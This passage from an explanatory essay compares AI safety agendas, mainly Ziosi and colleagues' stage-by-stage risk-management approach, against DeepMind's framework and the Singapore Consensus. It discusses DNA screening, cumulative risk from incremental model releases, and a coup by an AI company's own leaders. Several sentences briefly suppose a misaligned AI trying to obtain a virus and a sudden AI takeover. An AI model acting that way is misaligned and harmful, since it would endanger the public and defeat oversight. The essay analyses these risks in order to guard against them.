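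Some of the other priorities require very little agreement about scenarios. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would hinder both terrorists and a misaligned AI trying to obtain a virus. Patching critical software faster would help defend against any attacker. For abusive images, the contributors consider the science fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. More research effort, the only resource in the ten-unit model, would do little to increase adoption.

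Ziosi and colleagues, at Oxford and elsewhere, start from the stages by which an organisation manages any risk, rather than from a list of dangers. They collect the open problems at each stage, from planning and identification through analysis and evaluation to mitigation. They also suggest who should work on each problem, and say whether it comes from a lack of scientific agreement, a conflict with established methods or a failure to apply what people already know.

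One problem is identifying events that have never happened. Databases of AI incidents often rely on voluntary reports and may overrepresent incidents that got publicity. Lists of risks can look complete when they aren't. Engineers can work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes, but this method works badly when the causes affect one another, as they do in a race between companies. Scenarios help, though many harms appear only after other businesses have built a model into their products.

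This approach can catch dangers that a vivid scenario would miss. Ziosi and colleagues discuss developers who judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with an earlier one or a competitor's. If every model is 10% riskier than the one before, each step may look acceptable, but after ten steps the risk is 2.6 times what it was. A researcher watching for a sudden takeover might never check that total. But an engineer couldn't get the idea for something like MONA from a list of procedural problems. MONA came from thinking about one particular way training can go wrong.

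A coup by the people who run an AI company fits badly into all three agendas. DeepMind defines both misuse and misalignment as harm that the developer did not intend, so neither covers harm that the developer's own leaders planned. None of the seven areas in the Singapore Consensus is about seizing power. Ziosi and colleagues exclude no danger in advance, but a developer applies many of the procedures they discuss to itself. Regulators and outside evaluators also have a part in these procedures, and they would have to provide most of the protection against a coup of this kind.
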